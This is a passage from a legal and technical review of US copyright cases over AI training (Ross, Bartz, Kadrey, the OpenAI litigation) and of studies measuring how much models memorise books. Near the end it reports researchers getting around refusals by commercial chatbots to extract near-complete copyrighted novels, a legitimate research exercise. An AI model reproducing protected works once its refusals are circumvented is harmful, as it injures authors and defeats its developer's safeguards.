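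Mills is not very reliable, since the same article describes the Third Circuit as affirming a finding from *Bartz*, a California case. But the quotation is specific and fits Montgomery-Reeves's statement of facts, according to which Thomson Reuters used headnotes to train a search function called WestSearch Plus. The court probably found harm in both markets.

When Montgomery-Reeves summarises the grounds for the decision at the start of the opinion, she writes that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". She doesn't mention licensing there. The licence market therefore looks like additional support for a result that rested on direct competition, and the case did not test whether a licence market alone could defeat fair use. The facts would have been odd ones for testing that, because Ross had asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters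 had refused. The copying therefore did not cost Thomson Reuters a fee it was willing to accept from Ross.

### Bad faith and public benefit

The court said that Ross's attempts to get into Westlaw counted against the company to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. According to Brinsa, the court describes in a footnote how Ross tried to use the login of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this would break Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a solo lawyer, and another used a student account without revealing his employer.

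Ross also claimed a public benefit, arguing that its use "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). This argument did not save the defence. It would have been stronger if Ross could not have built the tool without the headnotes.

### Objections to the ruling

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect the expression, because protecting it would give someone control of the idea. There may be only a few short, accurate ways to say that a landlord must repair a stair he knows is broken. If Thomson Reuters owns one of them and can sue over close paraphrases, a competitor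 may find it hard to state the law. Companies that build legal research tools had raised merger in support of Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

The court thought the headnotes had the "creative spark" that copyright requires, because someone had to decide which points of law mattered and how to express them. The way Bibas chose the 2,243 headnotes also weakens the merger objection. He kept only those where the memo question's wording was close to the headnote's but not to the opinion's, so each point could be expressed in at least two ways, the judge's and the editor's. Two is still a small number, though, and the objection still has some force for very short headnotes. The court did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly can be copyrighted, since none of the 2,243 did so.

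A second objection is that copyright should not reach a use that never shows anyone the protected text. Ross raised this as one of its two questions on appeal, according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* on the AI lawsuit tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The objection applies Sag's theory of non-expressive use to training. It fits Ross's tool better than it fits most language models, because the tool could not reproduce a headnote or write a new one. If the theory fails even for Ross, it is not a complete defence in the Third Circuit. Sag could accept that result if he agreed that losing customers to Ross was the kind of market harm for which he makes an exception.

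Copyright owners welcomed the decision. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argued on behalf of the Copyright Alliance that the court's reasoning also threatens developers of generative models. The best argument for that view is that Ross's copying was in some ways easier to defend than theirs. Ross copied short, factual notes and published none of them, while a developer that trains on novels copies long creative works and may reproduce parts of them.

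### Rehearing and the Supreme Court

Ross asked all the active judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, complaining that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on December 2, 2026, and Ross's lawyers said the company would ask the Supreme Court to take the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

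Under the Supreme Court's rules, Ross has 90 days, until early March 2027, to ask the Court to review the decision, unless it gets an extension. The justices may prefer to wait until an appeals court rules on a generative model or the circuits disagree. Until they act, the decision binds federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, but not those in California or New York, where authors and publishers have brought the best-known suits over language models.

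### How far the ruling reaches

The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Lawyers nevertheless expect litigants to test its reasoning in the pending AI suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Several facts would be different in a suit over a general chatbot:

| | Ross's search tool | A general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
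| What users receive | Passages from public court opinions | New text, which may include memorised passages |
| Shared purpose with the copied work | Almost complete | Partial, and different for each kind of work |
| Other material to train on | Free opinions covering the same law | Older or licensed works, perhaps with worse results |
| Nature of the copied works | Largely factual | Often creative |
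| Evidence of lost customers | Some law firms switched | Much harder to trace to one author's book |

The differences in purpose, alternatives and lost customers mostly help the chatbot's developer, while the other two help the copyright owner. Purpose probably matters most. Hardly anyone subscribes to a chatbot to replace a particular novel, and a court that judges training by the finished product has to consider everything the product does.

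The ruling is more dangerous for specialised products than for general models. Suppose a developer trains a tax assistant on one publisher's commentary and sells the assistant to accountants who subscribe to that publisher. The developer's legal position would be very close to Ross's, even if the assistant never repeated a sentence of the commentary. Copying the same commentary would be easier to defend if it were a tiny part of a general model's training data. This gives developers an incentive to copy more works for a more general product, which may improve their position under factor one but also increases the number of owners who can sue.

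The court's reasoning about convenience could apply to any developer that had a usable alternative. A company that took pirated books because buying them was slow would have trouble justifying this as necessary in the Third Circuit. A language model developer can reply that, unlike Ross, it had no free substitute for modern prose. That reply fails if the developer's own tests show that its models lose very little without the disputed works, and the developer then has a reason to leave them out.

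The court did not decide who is responsible when a contractor does the copying, because Ross did not contest on appeal that it was responsible for LegalEase's actions. Developers that buy training examples from outside companies may want to know how the writers produced them, since Ross's liability began with drafters at another firm looking for an easy way to write questions.

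## Trial court rulings on training language models

In June 2025, fifteen months before the Third Circuit decided *Ross*, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether developers may train language models on copyrighted books without permission. Both called the training highly transformative and held it to be fair use. They disagreed about whether a developer must separately justify downloading pirated books and whether competition from AI-written books counts as harm. Both disagreements have continued in the much larger litigation against OpenAI in New York.

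### Anthropic's permanent library

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* in his *Order on Fair Use* of June 23, 2025. The plaintiffs were the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, had acquired their books in two ways. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies of books from shadow libraries. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". From 2024 it bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The employee in charge had also emailed major publishers about licences but let those conversations lapse.

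Anthropic put both sets of files in a central library that it meant to keep "forever". Engineers chose different subsets of the library to train different models. They also kept books they had decided not to train on, or not to use again.

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for one use, training. Alsup followed *Warhol* in looking at what the company had done with each copy, and found three uses: training models, replacing purchased print books with digital files, and building a permanent library from pirated copies.

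Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so Alsup had to resolve factual doubts in the authors' favour. He assumed that the models had memorised the books, that Anthropic had chosen the books for their expressive quality, and that it could have trained the models without them. He still ruled for Anthropic on training, though the authors had not claimed that Claude gave users any infringing text.

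### Meta's abandoned licence talks

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books.

Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the right to license books for training, and no organisation could license those rights collectively. Some publishers did not reply, and only one proposed a price.

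In October 2022, Meta downloaded LibGen, a shadow library, to test whether books improved its models, and planned to license similar works if they did. In spring 2023, after the question went to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated files instead. It then checked LibGen against the catalogues of publishers it had been negotiating with, found that it contained most of the available books, and ended the talks.

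Both sides asked for summary judgment. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as part of its effort to train a general-purpose model, so he reached one result where Alsup had reached three:

| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: scanning purchased books | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: training and downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For fair use | For | Against | For |
| Nature of the works | Against | Against | Against | Against |
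| Amount taken | For | For | Against | For |
| Market effect | For | Neutral | Against | For, on the evidence presented |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

Scanning the purchased books was the easiest of these uses to justify. Anthropic destroyed each paper book as it made the digital copy, so the number of copies stayed the same, and it did not share the digital copies outside the company.

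### Why both judges found training transformative

Alsup compared training the models on books to an aspiring writer reading in order to create something different. Chhabria relied on Llama's range of uses, such as editing emails, translating text and writing code. Several of the plaintiffs had used language models to find recipes or get tax advice. He found these purposes clearly different from those of novels, which people read for entertainment or education.

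Chhabria judged the training by the whole product, as the Third Circuit later did in *Ross*. The results differed because Ross's product did only one job, the same one as Westlaw. Chhabria added in a footnote that training a model designed to write books that compete with the originals could be less transformative. A developer therefore has a stronger defence for a general chatbot than for a novel-writing tool trained on the same books.

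The judges disagreed about whether training a model is like human learning. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that it is like teaching a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but concluded that it weighed against them. He reasoned that people don't pay an author each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing, and that making them do so would be unthinkable. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model, unlike a human reader, predicts missing words billions or trillions of times, and because training produces a tool that anyone can use to generate text.

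Neither judge relied on the idea that training ignores an author's expression. Meta had argued that it wanted only the functional elements of the books, as the engineers in *Sega* had wanted only those of the software. Chhabria answered that a model learns from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how writers express themselves. He distinguished *Google Books* on the ground that Google's search tool would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, while Llama needed good writing. This is a problem for Matthew Sag's theory of non-expressive use. Sag cites both decisions as consistent with precedent, and both reached the result he favours, but Chhabria rejected one of the main reasons for that result.

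Chhabria and Alsup also excused copying entire books. Chhabria reasoned that a whole book trains a model better than half of one. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that Anthropic did not need their particular books and could have paid staff to write good examples instead. Alsup conceded that this was a stronger point, but he required only that the copying be reasonably necessary. A developer that needs hundreds of thousands of books can justify copying any one of them about as well as any other. The Third Circuit was less willing to accept convenience as a reason for copying in *Ross*, but only after it had found almost no transformation.

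### The legal weight of pirated sources

Alsup held that Anthropic's pirated library was a separate use and that fair use did not excuse it. Anthropic could have bought the books, as it later did, so each pirated copy displaced a sale. He also doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it. He did not have to decide that question, because Anthropic had kept files it never trained on. The claim was due for trial when Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

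Chhabria agreed that downloading was a different act from training but thought it should be judged in light of its eventual purpose. He considered the argument that piracy cannot be fair use circular, because whether the copying was unlawful depends on whether it was fair use. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries. He thought this would almost certainly be fair use, though he acknowledged that the researcher would have fewer alternatives than Meta had.

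In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria considered the source of the books relevant. If Meta's downloads had helped the shadow libraries, for instance by bringing them advertising revenue, that could have counted against Meta under the first and fourth fair use factors, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of this. He doubted that bad faith should matter much, since a copier's morals do not affect whether readers will substitute the copy for the original.

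Different facts explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic kept a general library that hundreds of engineers could use for purposes other than training, while Meta's witnesses knew of no downloads except for training or related experiments. A later judge could follow both opinions by excusing pirated copies only if the developer uses them solely for training. But Alsup's broader rule would have condemned Meta's downloads too.

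Alsup seems to have the better argument on lost sales. Chhabria thought a few missed sales to AI developers could not outweigh such a transformative purpose. But under *Campbell*, courts must consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. Alsup asked what would follow if anyone who planned a fair use could first take a free copy of a book that was on sale. Anthropic's own lawyer had told him that such a rule for textbooks would destroy academic publishing.

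Alsup's ruling changes where developers get their books more than what authors earn. A developer can buy a second-hand copy, scan it and destroy the paper, and the author receives nothing from the sale. Developers still have a strong reason to buy, because a used book costs far less than the minimum statutory award of $750. Buying a book after pirating it does not remove the liability, though Alsup thought it might affect the size of the award.

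The ruling in *Kadrey* left Meta facing a claim over distribution. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that by default sends pieces of a file to other users during the download, and the plaintiffs claimed that it had distributed their books in this way. That claim continued because distribution is a separate right and neither side had asked for summary judgment on it. The plaintiffs also claimed that Meta had stripped out copyright notices. *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025) quotes a second order of June 27, in which Chhabria dismissed this claim because he had already found the copying fair.

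### Market dilution

Chhabria devoted much of his opinion to an argument that the authors had barely made. He called it market dilution, and it has five steps:

1. Training on copyrighted books makes a model better at writing books.
2. People use the model to produce competing books quickly, cheaply and in huge numbers.
3. Some readers choose those books over the ones in the training data, or never notice the originals among them.
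4. Authors lose enough income to weaken their incentive to write.
5. Factor four counts this loss even if none of the new books copies anyone's protected expression.

The first four steps are factual, and Chhabria expected them to hold for some books and not others. He doubted that AI books would take many readers from Agatha Christie, but thought they might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He considered typical romance and spy novels more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. News articles and gardening guides might be even more exposed, since readers mostly want accurate information from them.

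On the fifth step, he started from the Supreme Court's rule that only substitution counts. He reasoned that someone who buys a model's romance novel instead of a human author's has made a substitution, even if the two books share no protected text. Earlier courts had paid little attention to this kind of loss because one similar book does little damage, but a language model can generate millions. He predicted that authors with better evidence would often win, but this did not determine the result, since he ruled for Meta.

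Alsup had rejected the same theory two days earlier. He assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, but wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from a complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well". He held that copyright does not protect authors from competition, citing *Sega*. Chhabria called the comparison to schoolchildren inapt, because one person with a language model can produce countless books with very little time or creativity.

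Varying the schoolroom example helps separate these positions. Suppose a school illegally photocopied novels for a writing class, and a graduate later wrote a successful novel. A court would count the sales lost because the school copied the novels instead of buying them. It probably would not count the readers whom other novelists lost to the graduate. If so, the scale of AI output makes this second kind of loss larger but does not explain why the law should count it.

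Chhabria had a better answer to *Sega*. He reasoned that Accolade had copied Sega's code to reach functional elements that copyright does not protect, whereas a language model improves because it trains on the expression itself. But that answer is hard to reconcile with another part of his opinion. Under factor one, he dismissed evidence that Llama could imitate the plaintiffs' styles because nobody owns a style. Nobody owns a subject or genre either, yet he was prepared under factor four to count sales lost to books that shared only a subject or genre with the plaintiffs' books.

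He could reply that the two factors address different issues. Factor four concerns the effect of the defendant's use, which in this case was copying whole protected books, and the statute does not expressly require that effect to come through an infringing output. *Ross* gives this reading some support, because the Third Circuit counted the loss when law firms left Westlaw for a search tool that showed them no headnotes. But Ross was selling a direct replacement for the product it had copied from, whereas a chatbot does not directly replace any particular novel.

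Precedent probably favours Alsup's view on this point, but Chhabria's is compatible with the wording of section 107. A court that adopts the dilution theory will need some way to limit it. Authors Alliance, in its brief in the OpenAI litigation, warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If courts count lawful competition as harm, they could later apply the same theory to a search engine or to a human author who studied unlicensed copies.

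### Evidence that could prove or refute dilution

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion. One of their experts briefly discussed reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Chhabria found that this evidence did not show that Llama could write such books, that the books competed with the plaintiffs' own, or that they had reduced anyone's sales. He also found that it did not separate the effect of training on copyrighted books from the effect of language models in general.

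Meta's expert found no discernible drop in the plaintiffs' sales shortly after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. This is weak evidence that dilution does not happen, because the period was short, people could already generate text with other companies' models, and several of the plaintiffs were well-known writers of the kind Chhabria thought least exposed. It was enough because the plaintiffs offered no figures to counter it. Chhabria wrote that factor four would have gone to trial if they had presented any evidence a jury could have used to find for them.

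The last of the four gaps is the hardest to fill. Chhabria held that the right comparison is with a world in which language models exist but developers have not trained them on copyrighted books. An invented example shows how much this matters. A romance writer would sell 10,000 copies of a book if there were no AI novels. She would sell 8,800 if AI novels came only from models trained on public domain works, and 8,300 if the models had also trained on copyrighted novels without permission:

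| AI novels on the market | Copies sold | Loss from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | – |
| From models trained on public domain works only | 8,800 | 1,200 |
| From models also trained on unlicensed novels | 8,300 | 500 |

She has lost 1,700 sales to AI, but only 500 of them count as dilution caused by the copying. If developers learn to build equally good models from older books, that number falls towards zero even though she is no better off.

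Researchers could estimate the 500 by training two versions of a model, one with the disputed books and one without, and asking readers to choose between the novels the two versions produce. The comparison would have to be blind, because some readers may avoid any book they know a machine wrote. It would also have to cover whole novels, since the record in *Kadrey* suggested that training on books particularly helps models with long texts.

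The total of 1,700 would have to come from sales data. Researchers could compare established authors' sales before and after the increase in AI titles, both in genres where those titles have multiplied and in genres where they have not. Falling sales among lesser-known romance writers, with no similar fall among memoirists, would fit Chhabria's prediction. Steady sales in the genres with the most AI titles would be strong evidence against it. Counting the AI books on Amazon would not be enough to test the prediction, because many of them may sell no copies.

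To justify copying entire books under factor three, a developer wants to show that books make its models much better. Judge Chhabria noted that the same evidence helps authors under factor four, because a better model is a stronger competitor. But if the developer plays down the value of books, it weakens its justification for copying them.

### Licence fees and the charge of circularity

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* relied mainly on another kind of harm. They argued that Meta should have paid for permission to train on their books, and that by taking the books for free it had deprived them of licence fees and damaged the market for such licences.

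Judges Chhabria and Alsup both rejected, as a matter of law, the argument that lost licence fees for training count as market harm. Every defendant who pleads fair use has avoided paying for the use, so if the unpaid fee counted as harm, factor four would favour the owner in every case. The reasoning would also be circular, because the defendant owes a fee only if the use is unfair. Chhabria followed a 2020 Ninth Circuit decision, *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School*, under which lost fees for a transformative use do not count. Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop but held that the Copyright Act would not entitle authors to it.

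Owners reply that a market for training licenses exists. Alsup himself mentioned that another large technology company had agreed to license books for training from a major publisher. Courts have also counted lost licensing fees as harm when owners were already selling the right in question. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted them against a company whose researchers photocopied scientific articles that publishers already licensed for copying. It did so again in *TVEyes*, and the Third Circuit probably did in *Ross*.

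The licensing deals weaken the charge of circularity but don't fully answer it. They show that some developers will pay, but not that the law requires them to. A developer may be paying for clean files, early access to new material or protection from a lawsuit. Netanel found that film-makers often license clips that a court would probably let them use for free. The copying in *Texaco* and *Ross* was also barely transformative, if at all, so the owners in those cases had a better claim to the fees. A court that has already found training highly transformative has little reason to change the result because such deals exist.

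Licensing deals may matter more to a developer's claim that it had no practical alternative to unlicensed copying. In *Bartz*, Anthropic argued that negotiating licences would cost more than the licences were worth. In *Kadrey*, Meta warned that a ruling against it would badly harm the public interest. Judge Chhabria called the suggestion that language models would stop developing "nonsense". He reasoned that if books were as valuable as Meta said, developers would pay for them, and publishers would obtain the rights needed to sell licences in bulk. This prediction about the effects of a ruling for authors does not require counting unpaid licence fees as harm.

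### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office published an analysis of AI training in May 2025, a few weeks before the two rulings. The office advises Congress and the courts, but judges do not have to follow it, and neither Alsup nor Chhabria cited the report.

The office concluded that training a general model on a large and diverse dataset will often be transformative, but that the degree depends on how the model is used. A model used only for research, or for a closed task such as content moderation, is the easiest to defend. An image model trained further on a popular animated series so that it can generate the characters is the hardest. A music model trained on recordings to make new ones for the same listeners falls in between and is "at best, modestly transformative", even if none of its output resembles an existing recording. Using the same model to remove distortion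 from old recordings would be more transformative.

On this view, a developer can strengthen its case under factor one by restricting what its model will do. The office thought training may be more transformative if the finished system effectively refuses to reproduce protected works, or refuses to write expressive works at all. Refusing to write expressive works would also reduce dilution, but it would remove features that customers pay for. The office was more sceptical of systems that fetch and summarise news articles, because the summary may serve the same purpose as the article.

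The report rejected the comparison with human learning before Alsup made it. It argued that a student cannot justify copying every book in a library as education, and that a model, unlike a student, works from perfect copies and writes at superhuman speed. The first point seems stronger because copyright restricts copying, whereas speed matters only if competition from non-infringing works counts as harm. The office believed that it does, though it acknowledged that this was new legal territory. It also thought that knowingly using pirated works should weigh against a developer but not decide the case by itself.

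In the third report of its series on generative AI, the U.S. Copyright Office preferred voluntary licensing to government intervention, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration dismissed the head of the office the day after the report appeared. The office had labelled the report a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one without substantive changes. It had not published the final version by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

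### The litigation against OpenAI in New York

*In re OpenAI* combines suits by news publishers, authors and others against OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. The plaintiffs include the New York Times, the Authors Guild, and the novelists George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. The first authors sued in 2023, and several California cases later joined those in New York before Judge Sidney Stein, according to Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Stein had not certified the authors' proposed class as of November 20, 2026, according to Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

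The parties moved for summary judgment in early September 2026. OpenAI (2026) sought judgment against the authors, and it sought judgment against the news publishers in the *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The authors sought partial summary judgment in the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026). Microsoft and a group of five news organisations also filed motions. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers counted 10.8 million articles that OpenAI had taken, while OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs. Both figures could be accurate, because the first measures copying for training and the second measures what users received.

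Stein had extended the deadline for the last summary judgment briefs from October 16 to November 6, with no hearing date, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). The motions were still pending two weeks after that deadline, when Kang wrote.

Groups and scholars who are not parties to the case filed 56 amicus briefs to offer the court their views. Kang, whose organisation, Authors Alliance, wrote one of them, thinks this is probably a record number of copyright amicus briefs in a trial court. Of the briefs, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and eight neither. Kang cites a tally by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, in which at least 44 briefs discuss market dilution, the most discussed topic after the licence market.

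The Association of American Publishers warned Stein that publishers risk losing revenue and visibility to a flood of AI-generated books. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that, as the company's models improved, genre fiction authors would worry more about losing Amazon sales to them. The prediction is evidence that someone at OpenAI foresaw the competition, but it is not the evidence of actual or likely lost sales that Chhabria found missing.

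On the other side, Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, gave the example of readers who buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton*. Quinn has no right to keep non-infringing rivals off the market. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, supported the news publishers and argued that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem.

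In October 2025 Stein's court refused to strike the authors' claims that OpenAI had downloaded books from illegal sites, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't Strike Authors' Pirated Book Download Claims*. The ruling did not decide whether the downloads were fair use. Stein could treat them as a separate use, as Alsup did, or as a step in training, as Chhabria did.

Judge Stein is bound by Second Circuit precedent, of which *Google Books* favors OpenAI and *Texaco* and *TVEyes* favor the plaintiffs. In *Hachette*, the Second Circuit also inferred market harm without sales figures because the Internet Archive was giving away complete substitutes for the publishers' books. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Judge Chhabria to draw the same inference, but he refused because he would have had to assume that people would use Llama to write books and that readers would buy those books instead of the plaintiffs'.

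The news publishers may be better placed than the novelists to prove harm. Chhabria thought news was especially vulnerable because a reader who gets an accurate account of an event from a chatbot may not need the article. Lost visits to publishers' websites are also easier to measure than the effect of AI fiction on one novelist's sales. Publishers would still have to separate the effect of training from the effect of fetching current articles, which is a different use and may be harder to defend.

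Other trial judges may rule before Stein does. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* listed suits against Google, Stability AI and Nvidia as likely to reach decisive motions during 2026, and music publishers are pressing similar claims against Anthropic. If Stein finds a real factual dispute about lost sales or readers, a jury may have to resolve it before he can decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use.

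## Tests of how much models reproduce, and what courts make of them

The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* saw no evidence that the models output substantial text from the plaintiffs' books to users. Researchers have since extracted nearly complete novels from a few models, but almost nothing of most other books from the same models. A court that relies on such tests has to ask which book and model they covered, and how hard the testers had to try.

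### How researchers measure memorisation

Nobody can read a novel directly from a model's weights, so researchers infer memorisation from the text they can extract. They usually take 100 consecutive tokens from a book (roughly 75 words), give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

A single attempt gives only a yes or a no. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce the passage once and then not again. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the chance of a match instead. Multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the 50 correct tokens gives the chance that it will produce the whole passage. If every correct token had the same probability, the results would be:

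| Probability of each correct token | Chance of all 50 in a row | Average attempts for one exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | about 70,000 |
| 50% | less than one in a quadrillion | more than a quadrillion |

A single unlikely token can sharply reduce the chance that a model reproduces a passage word for word. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 99%, the chance of generating the whole passage is 60.5%. If one of those tokens has a probability of 1% instead, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

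Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if a model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it. To meet this threshold, the correct tokens need an average probability of about 87%, which is very unlikely for ordinary prose that the model has not memorised. They checked the threshold on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage had more than a one in a quadrillion chance of being reproduced.

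To cover a whole book, the researchers repeated the calculation every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They reported coverage, the share of the book's text that falls within at least one extractable continuation. Each test supplies 50 tokens of the real text to get the next 50, so high coverage does not mean that anyone could read the book this way.

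### Large differences between books

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They picked half the books at random, and the other half included bestsellers, obscure works and books by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books.

Averages hide the exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3 as a whole, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The contrast is just as sharp between the first *Harry Potter* novel and *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Coverage depends on how likely a passage must be before it counts:

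| Model | Book | At least a 1% chance | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

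All three models had trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does not determine whether a model memorises it. Larger models generally memorise more, and Meta's newer models memorised more than its older ones. Models are also more likely to memorise popular books, probably because websites repeat parts of them. The developer's training choices matter too. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49%, compared with 4% and 6% for two Chinese models of similar size.

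In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the entire first *Harry Potter* book from a prompt containing only its opening words. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The results also depend on how much of the book the tester puts in the prompt. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. If one method finds low coverage, a better one may still find more.

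Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because each author would have to prove what a particular model retained of their work. The objection is weaker for claims about training copies, because a developer that downloaded and trained on a whole dataset copied every book in it, regardless of what the model retained.

### Tests of commercial chatbots

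Commercial products add safeguards that downloadable models often lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. The researchers tried 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright, and counted only nearly exact runs of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text on request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get around the refusals. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they obtained:

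| Product | Share of the book | Longest run, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, because the researchers used different settings for each. *Harry Potter* was also not typical, since most attempts on copyrighted books recovered no more than a tenth of the text. The method failed on all four products for one romance novel, *The Duchess War*. But even the 4% of *Harry Potter* recovered from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter.

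The researchers gave the companies 90 days' notice before publishing, and the method still worked on some of the products when that period ended. All four products are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about what current chatbots will reproduce, but they are better evidence that a refusal can conceal memorised text without removing it. A March 2026 study cited by Lemley and Cooper (2026) in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* supports that reading. In that study, further training on some books enabled models to reproduce other copyrighted books that they had memorised earlier.

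### What deduplication achieves

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated text from the training data. According to the 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, models trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorised text as models trained on the same data without exact and near duplicates.

*Merlin* (2026) summarises a finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that a slightly altered copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an identical one. A developer that deletes only identical files will therefore leave much of the repetition in place when a novel circulates in several editions or scans. Repetition also predicts which passages a model will memorise in later training. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), duplicate counts accounted for most memorisation in datasets with much repeated text.

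The tenfold reduction is an average, so it does not guarantee a similar reduction for any one book. Removing a book entirely also does not always prevent a model from completing passages in it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models completed target text even after researchers had filtered it out. Cooper and colleagues found an example with Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could complete a few passages in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A copyright owner who extracts a famous quotation from a model has therefore not shown that the developer trained on the book.

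### What output filters miss and what they block

Output filters work after training. The simplest compare the model's text with a list of protected works. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code, can check about 150 characters at a time against public code and hide suggestions that match or nearly match. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of safeguard and found that none did well on every measure, including reduced copying, retention of facts and speed.

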